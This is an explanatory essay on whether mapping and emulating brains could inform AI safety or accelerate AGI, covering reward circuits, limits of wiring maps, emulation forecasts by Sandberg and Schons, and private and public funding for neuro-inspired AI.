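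Some evidence suggests that these regions are unusually varied. Adam Marblestone's Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant for a mouse and drive it to seek company. These findings would be expected if genes specify many particular circuits in these regions and a more general learning system elsewhere. But the hypothalamus also controls hunger, temperature and hormones, so many of its cell types may have nothing to do with social behaviour.

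The bigger problem is that wiring may explain less in the hypothalamus than in other parts of the brain. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes describes the neurons that release oxytocin while a mother nurses. They fire together in bursts every few minutes, which makes the milk flow, although neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. Researchers took about twenty years to explain how the neurons do this, and their 2008 model relies on chemicals that the neurons release from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

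Byrnes uses this example to argue against emulating a brain without understanding it, but it also weakens the case for mapping the hypothalamus, because a wiring map alone would not show how these cells coordinate. Byrnes would prefer a map that also labelled neuropeptides and their receptors, which would be far more useful.

Researchers may also learn too little about people from a mouse map. Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ even from those of chimpanzees. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, expect the price of a mouse map to fall to about $30 million. A human hypothalamus is roughly 4 cubic centimetres, eight times the volume of a mouse's whole brain, so mapping it at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost about $240 million. The human brainstem is several times larger than the hypothalamus.

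### Marblestone's case for many reward functions

Developers train an AI system to reduce its loss function, which measures how badly it is doing. A language model is first trained with a simple loss function that scores how well it predicts the next piece of text. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many loss and reward functions, suited to different regions and switched on at different ages. Together they would form a curriculum, which might explain how people learn so much from so little data.

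Genes can't anticipate what a person will need to care about. A researcher may feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of an admired colleague, but no gene encodes the idea of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem with learned predictors called Thought Assessors.

Consider flinching. An innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. A Thought Assessor receives signals from the concepts active in the cortex and learns to predict the flinch. In the simplest version, if c_i is the activity of concept i and w_i its weight, the prediction is

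p = Σ w_i c_i,

and after each event every weight changes by

Δw_i = η(s − p)c_i.

Here s is 1 if a flinch followed and 0 if it didn't, and η is the learning rate. Concepts that are often active just before a flinch gain weight. Eventually the concept of a spider produces a high prediction by itself, so a person is alarmed to hear that there is a spider on their back even though the innate circuit has detected nothing.

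Songbirds provide some of the best evidence that rewards can depend on learned information. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the memorised one. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the reward also depends on the social setting. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre.

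In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a computational model of how one simple innate cue could lead to more complex learning in infants. The model uses this cue, one object making another move, to learn what hands look like. It then uses hands, along with an innate ability to detect faces, to learn where people are looking.

This evidence makes specialised rewards plausible, but it doesn't show that they explain why people learn from less data than AI does. Developers could test that by training identical networks on the same data, some with one simple loss function and others with several specialised ones. They could start without a brain map, though a map might later suggest better loss functions to try.

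### Using a map to narrow the hypotheses

In the interview with Patel, Marblestone says that neuroscientists should describe the brain as engineers describe a neural network, by its architecture, learning rule, starting state and loss functions. They need not explain how it represents the Golden Gate Bridge, since that depends on a complicated pattern the brain has learned. Marblestone gives examples of basic facts that researchers still lack:

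- how many kinds of dopamine signal the brain has
- whether the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual areas.

Researchers can answer such questions one at a time with experiments, but a map of the brain's connections could let them answer many at once. Marblestone describes a connectome as "a huge number of additional constraints" on theories of how the brain learns. For example, if there were 1,000 rival theories, ten independent facts that each ruled out half of those remaining would leave about one.

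Ruling out candidate accounts of how the brain works with a map can identify the right one only if it is among the candidates. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki argues that the concepts of psychology and AI are the wrong vocabulary for describing a brain. If he is right, researchers could use a map to rule out every candidate and still not know what should replace them.

Patel objects that researchers can read every connection strength in a language model and still can't explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone answers that they do understand the model in one sense, because they know its architecture, learning rule and training data. Patel points out that they know these things because they built the model, not because they read its weights. This reply is convincing for the learning rule, which the weights hardly reveal, but less so for architecture, since anyone with the full network could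 count its layers and see what connects to what. Similarly, a brain map is more likely to reveal architecture than a learning rule.

### Whether reward circuits also increase capability

Byrnes bases his safety argument on the distinction between what an AI system is rewarded for and how it learns to earn the reward. Developers need a powerful learning method to build AGI, but they could use almost any reward. Byrnes therefore says that progress on designing good rewards "doesn't have to happen before AGI, or ever". Safety researchers have to pursue it deliberately, and a map of the brain's reward circuits would help them.

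Patel suggests that even a ruthless AGI would need drives such as curiosity. Marblestone agrees but thinks it would need only a few, and points out that language models learned language without an infant's interest in faces.

This is hard to reconcile with Marblestone's hypothesis. If specialised rewards are what let people learn from little data, publishing a map of the circuits that produce them would help anyone trying to build AGI. The safety argument would then work only if the rewards that make people learn efficiently were largely separate from those that make them kind. Some overlap seems likely, since a child's interest in faces and voices helps with learning to talk and probably also with learning to care about other people.

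Byrnes accepts some chance that even an ideal mapping project would bring AGI forward, but considers it small enough to be worth taking.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Jain and Lichtman, who both work on brain mapping, agree that wiring alone gives an incomplete picture of how a brain works. The table lists the main gaps.

| Missing information | Why it matters | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
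| Strength of each synapse | The same wiring can behave differently with different strengths | Size of the synapse |
| Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin | They can change how a whole circuit behaves without changing its wiring | Molecular labels in expanded tissue |
| Electrical properties of each neuron | They determine when it fires | Recordings from the same tissue |
| Rules of plasticity | They determine how the brain learns | Long recordings, or maps of several animals |

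The first gap may be the easiest to fill. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in mouse cortex, examined the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that larger ones were reliably stronger. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that synapse size reveals only one electrical property, and that slower changes inside the cell would be harder to discover.

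Taste aversion shows how slow those changes can be. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it, but it doesn't learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. The new taste sets off two molecular processes in the neurons involved. Both start within about half an hour, and one ends after roughly three hours and the other after roughly eight. A neuroscientist who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds would get results that made no sense.

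Jain and Lichtman propose using machine learning to estimate the missing numbers, by fitting a model to recordings and a wiring map from the same tissue. But several different sets of numbers can fit almost equally well, as Lappalainen's fly models showed. Even a tiny circuit can remain unexplained after decades of work. About thirty neurons control the rhythms of a crab's or lobster's stomach. Researchers know how these neurons connect but still can't fully explain how they produce the rhythms.

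This failure matters much less for building an AI system than for building an emulation. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes argues that the useful part of what a circuit does must be fairly simple, however strange its mechanism. Byrnes is less confident that this holds for the hypothalamus and brainstem, because evolution may have kept an instinct that helps in 500 situations and harms in 499, and such an instinct might have no simple description. Reward circuits could therefore be among the hardest parts of the brain to translate into code, which is another problem for the safety case.

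### The microprocessor test

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, challenged the belief that neuroscientists mainly need more data. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor whose wiring and workings engineers fully understand. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran three early video games, which let them record or remove any transistor. They then applied popular neuroscience methods to see whether these would reveal how the chip works.

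"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running three video games. One experiment removed the transistors one at a time and checked which games still started. Some transistors were essential to only one game. A neuroscientist who found the same thing in a brain might conclude that the brain had a circuit for Donkey Kong, but transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. The other methods also found patterns in the data without explaining how the chip processes information.

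Two differences could make a brain easier to analyse than a chip. Transistors are nearly identical, while neurons come in thousands of types, and a neuron's type may give clues to its function. A video game's instructions are also stored outside the processor that runs it, whereas much of what an animal has learned is in the wiring of its brain.

Jonas and Kording tested methods that look for patterns without a theory of what the chip does. An engineer who knows what an adder looks like could find one in the wiring diagram. Marblestone similarly plans to start with candidate algorithms from AI and check which fit the brain. Jain and Lichtman suggest looking in the cortex for connections that could serve the same function as a transformer's attention. The chip study is therefore good evidence that a complete map isn't enough on its own to explain how a system works, but weaker evidence against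 combining a map with a good theory. A useful follow-up would give researchers the chip's wiring and a list of possible components, some of them wrong, and test whether they could pick the right ones.

The study also shows a limit in how Jain and Lichtman define understanding. Two of their three tests are simulating a circuit's activity and predicting the effects of damage. The simulated chip passes both almost by definition, yet neuroscientists using it would not know how the chip works. A brain model could pass the same tests without an AI developer learning any principle to borrow. Jain and Lichtman also hope for more, including ideas about sparse wiring and the structural basis of learning rules, but a good simulation would not automatically provide them.

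### Whether emulation requires understanding

Byrnes thinks that copying a brain without understanding it is unlikely to work, and that anyone who understood a brain well enough to emulate it could already build AGI on the same principles. An emulation has to get every strange mechanism right, whereas an AGI needs only the useful functions. If a simulated brain misbehaves, its makers have to work out what is missing, which is very hard if they don't know what each part is for.

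Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who coined the term "whole brain emulation", has moved towards this view. MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) quotes him as saying that copying the timing and patterns of spikes may often be enough, as in Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus. In a later interview, Koene called it a bit naive to think emulators could simply scan the mechanisms and put them together. To check a model hippocampus, they would need to know what a real one does. He still believes they could copy an individual without understanding what makes that person unique, provided they understood human brains in general.

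Before Byrnes, Nick Bostrom warned in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that emulation research could produce another kind of AGI first. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom sees emulation as coupled with "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without faithfully copying it. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation the same year as the book, Bostrom predicts that emulation work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude copy of a human mind.

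In the same article, Bostrom says that emulation itself would require "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". These claims are compatible because a team might be able to copy a brain without a theory of how it works, but its partial results would be useful to people with other aims, who could finish sooner.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* extends this argument to research that produces no theory. A team trying to copy a brain without extracting any principles would still have to test its methods on small models. Once it could copy a whole brain, other people could use its tools to copy a piece of cortex, connect many copies of that piece, and train the result like any other AI system. They wouldn't need to understand why it worked, just as developers build language models without fully understanding them.

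The scenario is plausible, but it assumes that a piece of simulated cortex would learn well without the body and brain it evolved in, and that it would outperform an ordinary network given the same computing power. No experiment has shown either. If the cortex model left out plasticity, it might offer nothing new. The post's author concedes this, saying that a simulated person who behaved normally for one minute but couldn't learn would be like today's language models.

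### The case for copying without understanding

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson makes the best-known case for copying the brain. Hanson argues that the brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical features that carry its signals should be largely separate from everything else in its cells. An emulator could then reproduce the signals and ignore the rest, as artificial ears and eyes already do.

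But those devices replace parts at the edge of the nervous system, where engineers know what signals to deliver and the brain can adapt to imperfect ones. In Byrnes's examples, signalling does not separate neatly from the cell's other chemistry. Hanson also allows up to a thousand years for the necessary science. The argument is mainly about whether emulation is possible, so it gives little reason to expect emulation before other kinds of AGI.

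A comment under *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes a cruder kind of copying. Researchers would fill a mouse's cage with cameras and sensors, build a virtual version of the cage, and train an artificial network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. This would require much less neuroscience than building an emulation neuron by neuron. But the network would copy the mouse's behaviour and could work quite differently inside, like the language model trained on a diary. If the method worked, it would probably produce capable AI systems well before it produced a faithful copy of a person.

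Language models offer some support for the idea that researchers could copy a brain before understanding it. A commenter under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that researchers can see every activation in these models but have not derived a theory of intelligence from them. Researchers might likewise run an emulated brain for years without discovering its algorithms.

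Byrnes allows that emulation might arrive a year or two before other AGI, given enough effort and luck, if cheap mapping produced complete human connectomes before anyone worked out how the cortex learns. That lead would disappear if the researchers building the emulation published the principles they had learned.

### The safety case for and against mapping

Marblestone and Payne use the safety argument to propose that the US government spend $150 million over five years on complete maps of five brains, from a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose species with very different social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Differences between the maps could help identify the circuits behind these behaviours. Both have a stake in the proposal, since Marblestone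 co-founded the organisation that created E11 Bio, which Payne leads, and the project would use technology similar to E11 Bio's.

The comparison would be hard to interpret. The four species also differ in diet, eyesight and way of life, so most differences in their wiring would probably be unrelated to sociability. Comparing several prairie voles with several meadow voles, a closely related species that doesn't usually form lasting pairs, would be a cleaner test.

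Byrnes expects AGI to need a brain-like combination of continuous learning and built-in drives. Marblestone acknowledges in his essay that if language models can reach general intelligence without that combination, Byrnes's theory has little bearing on AI safety. The progress of language models since 2023 makes that possibility harder to dismiss. Marblestone and Payne argue that brain maps would still help, because developers already train language models with rewards, such as people's ratings of their answers. These rewards shape what a model does but may leave its goals unchanged, which is a real problem. However, Marblestone and Payne don't explain how a circuit that responds to smell and touch would become a better reward for a language model.

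The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely to teach researchers much about human values that they couldn't learn more cheaply from people and language models. This seems right about what people value, but less convincing about how a developing brain comes to value those things, which surveys and text can't show directly.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that research on reward circuits is fairly safe because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, but that for the same reason it probably can't show whether a powerful mind would keep its values as it learned and changed itself. Byrnes replies that each human generation hands power to the next without any guarantee that its values will last, and that giving an AGI good dispositions would be a real achievement. The paper answers that people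 can trust their successors to share their values largely because those successors are human, which an AGI would not be.

A separate argument for emulation is that it could be safer, because an emulated person would begin with human values and people have long experience of how humans behave. Bostrom doubts how far this helps, since a copy good enough to do useful work might not be accurate enough to preserve someone's character, and nobody knows how an emulation would behave after people modified it. In a 2017 comparison of AGI built from scratch, brain-inspired AGI and emulation, Eth cites Bostrom's view that brain-inspired AGI is the least safe of the three. If work on emulation is likely to produce brain-inspired AGI first, the safety of a finished emulation is a poor reason to start that work.

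Byrnes and the post's author disagree most about how much acceleration to accept in return for safety research. Byrnes would accept a small risk of bringing AGI forward for a good chance of learning how human drives work. The author would rather delay AGI, and thinks funders have often misjudged this kind of trade.

Researchers could reduce the risk by mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem. This would provide most of the information Byrnes wants without publishing a complete map of the cortex, though it would not remove the risk if the brain's rewards are themselves a source of its intelligence. Marblestone already suggests mapping only these regions in people, because mapping a whole human brain would cost too much.

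## Forecasts and funding: whether brain research will arrive in time to affect AGI

Brain maps can contribute to AGI only if AI developers learn something useful from them before building it by other means. Current forecasts put the first human brain emulation after AGI, probably by a decade or more. Emulations of fly or fish brains might come sooner, and so might a useful principle learned from a small piece of cortex. Most new private funding is going into the search for such principles.

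### Sandberg's 2014 model

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives 2064 as the median date for human brain emulation, assuming it is ever achieved. People who discuss emulation often omit this condition and quote 2064 as the expected date.

A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results vary. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. In each one, emulation arrives once computers are powerful enough, someone can scan a whole human brain, and neuroscientists can turn the scan into a working model. The slowest of the three sets the date:

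arrival = max(hardware, start + scanning, start + neuroscience).

Sandberg chose the inputs as follows:

- The level of detail an emulation needs varies around a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour. This determines how much computing it takes.
- The project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, with each factor of ten equally likely.
- Computing power per dollar follows an S-shaped curve fitted to past data, so it eventually levels off.
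- Serious work on scanning whole brains starts at some point within 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten.
- The neuroscience starts at the same time, but its duration is much less certain, with a spread of 30 years.

Half of the successful scenarios fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Two alternative versions show that the results depend heavily on the computing trend.

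| Computing trend | Median date, if emulation arrives | Middle half of dates | Scenarios in which computers never suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

If the 20% of failures are counted, the main version doesn't give emulation an even chance until the early 2070s. In the version with the earliest median, emulation is also slightly more likely never to arrive. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines the author's own guesses.

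The guess about hardware now looks too pessimistic, because AI companies already own clusters that could run at least the simpler kinds of human emulation. Hardware is therefore less likely to arrive last. Without the hardware condition, Sandberg's other inputs give a median date of about 2054, assuming the time for neuroscience follows the same kind of bell curve as scanning but with three times the spread. If serious scanning work began in 2023, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched its programme to map part of a mouse brain, the median moves to about 2047.

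Which technology arrives last also affects how much warning people would get. Sandberg expected plenty of warning if hardware came last, because emulations of small animals would already be working. If neuroscience came last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computers could already run many copies of an emulation.

### Schons's estimates

Schons reached a similar decade for human emulation in the Asimov Press essay, using cost trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers.

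| Emulation | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | If things go worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | 2029 to 2034 | $100 million | – |
| Mouse | 2030s | $1 billion | 2040s, $10 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2060s to late 2090s, hundreds of billions |

The mouse and human estimates depend on success with the smaller brain. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals or people, so they would be generic brains and not copies of an individual.

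The budget for emulating a human brain looks low even as an optimistic figure. Schons extrapolates that, at today's equipment prices, the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, more than the tens of billions allowed for the whole emulation. Equipment would have to become much cheaper for the budget to be enough. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* still described modelling the human brain as out of reach. Google's next targets are a fully proofread zebrafish map and a map of part of a mouse brain.

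Meeting those dates would also require far more money than the field has. The 2026 LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts funding specifically for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, it would take 33 years to fund a $1 billion mouse emulation and 1,000 years to fund a $30 billion human one.

Schons doubts that AI would bring these dates forward by much. It will greatly speed up some steps, especially proofreading, but emulation takes dozens of steps, many of them sequential, and chemistry limits how fast tissue can be prepared. Schons began studying emulation mainly in the hope of making advanced AI safer, but is now less sure that emulation can do so because AI is developing so quickly.

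### Comparison with AGI forecasts

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten (2031 to 2036). In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the single most likely year for AGI is before 2030. Both forecasts are personal judgements and could be wrong by many years. But even 2046, the end of the memo's 20-year range, is slightly earlier than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

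The state of AI in late 2026 makes the earlier dates easier to believe. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved several famous open problems in mathematics, while neuroscientists have not yet emulated a worm.

Smaller projects could still affect AGI. Schons's dates for a fly or fish emulation overlap with the memo's dates for AGI, as does the early part of the range for a mouse. Researchers could also find a learning rule in a small sample of tissue long before anyone finished a whole brain. But engineers would then have to build the rule into a large AI system. If that took seven years, as it did for deep learning, a rule discovered in 2033 would reach large systems around 2040. AI tools would probably shorten the delay, but they would also speed up work on systems that don't use the rule.

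### Emulation after AGI

An AGI could take over much of the work on emulation, including the proofreading and the software. According to the memo, a human emulation would still take about a year or more after AGI, because several stages involve living cells or preserved tissue.

| Stage | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons change with experience | 3 to 12 months | Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and most new rounds of experiments need a new batch |
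| Emulating a mouse and checking the result | 2 to 4 months | Each correction takes weeks to months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

These stages add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo estimates the total at about 6 months in a very optimistic case and over 12 months in a more realistic one.

The stages have to happen largely in order. A mouse emulation is a useful test only if its makers know roughly how neurons learn. Scanning a human brain before a successful mouse test would be risky, because scanning destroys the brain. If the team later found that it had failed to label an important molecule, it could not scan the same brain again.

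More funding could shorten only part of the timeline. By the memo's figures, scanning a human brain in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes of a type nobody has built yet. But extra microscopes would not make the tissue absorb chemicals faster or the neurons mature sooner.

The first stage is the most uncertain. An AGI might simulate the chemistry of synapses well enough to replace most experiments, though the memo's author thinks it would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results. The author also doubts that a superintelligence could find a much faster way to scan, since any method has to extract petabytes of information from deep inside a brain. However, the author acknowledges not having looked very hard at the alternatives.

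The estimate could also be too short. Suppose researchers want to know whether an emulated mouse remembers a task after six months. Even if the emulation runs five times faster than real time, they have to wait six months to test the real mouse for comparison. A team that wanted to trust an emulated person with long projects would need even longer tests.

By the time a human emulation worked, it would have to compete with AGI. According to the memo, running one would cost an estimated $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a skilled worker. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, the same amount of work would cost 40 times as much as hiring a person, so an emulation would be useful mainly for work that specifically needed a human mind.

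The memo's best case for emulation is a world in which countries halt further AI development soon after AGI and want copies of trusted people to help them decide what to do next. It gives this a probability of about 1%. Even then, early funding would help little. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months, then finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance of finishing before the collapse by about

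hΔe^(−hT).

The memo estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would save only about 0.3 months (Δ), because an AGI would quickly redo or surpass most of the earlier work. The resulting gain is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With T at 12 months, the gain is at most 0.9 percentage points.

These calculations apply only to emulating a person. They don't show whether brain research could contribute to AGI itself, as most of the new funders hope.

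### Who is paying, and for what

The largest private commitments come from the Astera Institute, a philanthropy founded by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Astera (2025) announced over $600 million across ten years for neuroscience led by Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. Tsao suspects that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, as people build sentences from words and grammar. Her team plans to record large numbers of neurons, work out the neural code, and then stimulate neurons to create or change a perception.

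This is a stronger test than predicting recordings, and it doesn't require an emulation or a synapse-level map of a whole brain. Astera is also building an atlas of the macaque brain that combines imaging, anatomy and connectivity.

McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced over $1 billion for AGI over the next decade, compared with at least $600 million for neuroscience. George came from Google DeepMind and earlier worked at Vicarious, which was known for software that could solve text CAPTCHAs after relatively few examples. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the $1 billion includes the neuroscience money. Astera's total is therefore over $1 billion if it does and over $1.6 billion if it doesn't.

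McCaleb argues that companies have concentrated on making transformers larger and left other designs underexplored. The announcement says that current AI can't plan over long sequences of actions, learn continuously, or learn from a handful of examples as people do. The point about planning has weakened since February, because agents can now complete day-long software tasks. Continuous learning and learning from little data remain better reasons to study brains.

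According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the AI team measures its progress on tasks where people do much better than the best AI. This is a sensible way to look for missing principles, but there are fewer and fewer such tasks.

Astera has announced plans and staff but apparently no research results so far. In late November 2026, Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* listed three announcements and an essay as recent items. The neuroscience programme is only a year old, and experiments with trained animals take a long time, so the lack of results is weak evidence about whether the ideas are good. Outsiders may find later progress hard to follow, because the AI team is under no pressure to publish and Tsao's team will publish outside traditional journals. Astera does promise in *Neuro* to share the results, data and code from Tsao's team as they come.

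Flourish, the startup that wants to copy principles from cortical columns, has a more commercial aim. It raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. If the breakthrough is a more energy-efficient way to run AI, it could speed up AI development without teaching researchers anything about general intelligence.

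Eon Systems is the main company trying to emulate whole brains. It announced its virtual fly in March 2026 and, as The Decoder reported, plans to emulate a mouse within two years. That would be several years earlier than Schons's optimistic range. The NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. To emulate a mouse from measured wiring by 2028, Eon would need scans of about 30 times as much tissue as BRAIN CONNECTS expects to scan by then. A simulation with guessed wiring could appear much sooner, but it would not be an emulation.

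Eon's claims about the fly are also a reason for caution. Eon Systems (2026) claims "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly. Shiu's earlier model had the same score, but for predictions about neurons and simple reflexes, not for a fly's behaviour as a whole.

Public money mostly pays for understanding the brain and treating its diseases. The NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025), the main US public programme, calls a deep understanding of how the human brain works one of the greatest challenges of this generation. Davi Bock's $19 million project will apply fast electron microscopy to brains and many other kinds of biology. Stanford's digital twin is closer to AI, but The Transmitter reports that questions remain about its usefulness and feasibility. Government support can also be unreliable. Changes in US funding disrupted the Harvard-led mouse mapping project in early 2025, and if trained staff leave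 during a disruption, a project can lose expertise as well as time.

The table converts the main sums to yearly rates.

| Funding | Total | Rough rate per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astera, neuroscience | Over $600 million in ten years | $60 million | Finding and testing the brain's code |
| Astera, AGI | Over $1 billion in ten years, possibly including the row above | $100 million | Brain-inspired AI |
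| Flourish | $500 million | $100 million, if spent over five years | Energy-efficient AI |
| Work specifically on emulation | – | Low tens of millions | Emulating brains |
| AI industry | – | Hundreds of billions | Mostly conventional AI |

Astera and Flourish together may spend up to about $260 million a year, perhaps ten times as much as everyone spends specifically on emulation. Investors and philanthropists evidently prefer borrowing principles from brains to copying them whole. Even $260 million is about a thousandth of what the AI industry spends each year.

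*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. If 500 people shared $30 million a year, each would have $60,000, which would hardly cover salaries, let alone microscopes, so ordinary neuroscience grants must support much of their work. One large donor could make a big difference in a field this small, but not immediately. According to the memo, hiring, training and building laboratories take years, and a sudden $1 billion would probably bring almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away.

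### The case for hedging

Brain research would have more time to contribute if current AI methods stopped improving. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, argues for funding brain research in case that happens. Koene starts from Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI developers will either reach AGI within about a decade or face much slower progress.

Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective computing power, which combines spending, better chips and better algorithms. At its fastest, Moore's law multiplied computing power by 10 to about 30 times in a decade. Aschenbrenner expected effective computing power to grow 100,000-fold in four years and more than ten-billion-fold over the 2020s. But much of this growth can happen only once. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending after a single cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Designers can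 specialise chips for AI only so far. Algorithms will probably keep improving, but more slowly once most of the available talent works on them. Aschenbrenner therefore expected a "slow slog" after the early 2030s if AGI had not arrived by then.

Koene adds that, at some point, running a larger AI system to do research would cost more than hiring human researchers. Progress would then depend on new ideas about how to build intelligent systems, some of which might have to come from studying the brain. For those ideas to be ready in the 2030s, work on them would need to start now.

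The argument about timing is reasonable. If Schons is right, a fly or fish emulation, and perhaps a mouse emulation, would arrive around when the slowdown would begin. But Koene's argument also depends on the missing ideas coming from brains. Most of the major advances in AI since 2010 owed little to neuroscience, so engineers might find the next ones without it too. Existing AI models would also still be available during a slowdown to help them search.

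Koene gives two reasons to emulate whole brains instead of studying their parts. Intelligence may depend on how brain regions work together, each with its own algorithm, and a study of one region would miss this. A circuit copied from real tissue would also let researchers follow a single thought from beginning to end and test what causes what. Both reasons support mapping and modelling several connected regions in the same animal. A mouse brain would be enough for most of the questions an AI developer might ask, and neither reason requires emulating a human one.

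The slowdown has not come so far. AI models continued to improve quickly through 2026, and companies are still increasing their spending on computing. This weakens the case for hedging, because each advance makes it more likely that developers will reach AGI without new ideas from the brain. It doesn't refute Koene, who was describing what would happen after spending stopped growing. Koene expected the answer to be clear within a few years.

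Several developments would make the hedge more attractive:

- Several leading developers train models with ten times as much computing and find little improvement on unfamiliar tasks. A disappointing result from one company could simply be a mistake in training.
- AI systems that do research come to cost more than human researchers of the same ability, which is Koene's own test.
- Models still need far more examples than people do, or still can't learn continuously, after developers have worked hard on both problems. A slowdown of this kind would point to the brain more clearly than a general one, since brains already do both.
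- A component copied from a brain improves a large AI system more than an equal amount of extra data or computing does, and a scrambled version of the component doesn't.

The last of these would strengthen the case for brain research even if conventional AI kept improving. Developers could also test it now, without waiting for a slowdown or a complete map of a mouse brain.
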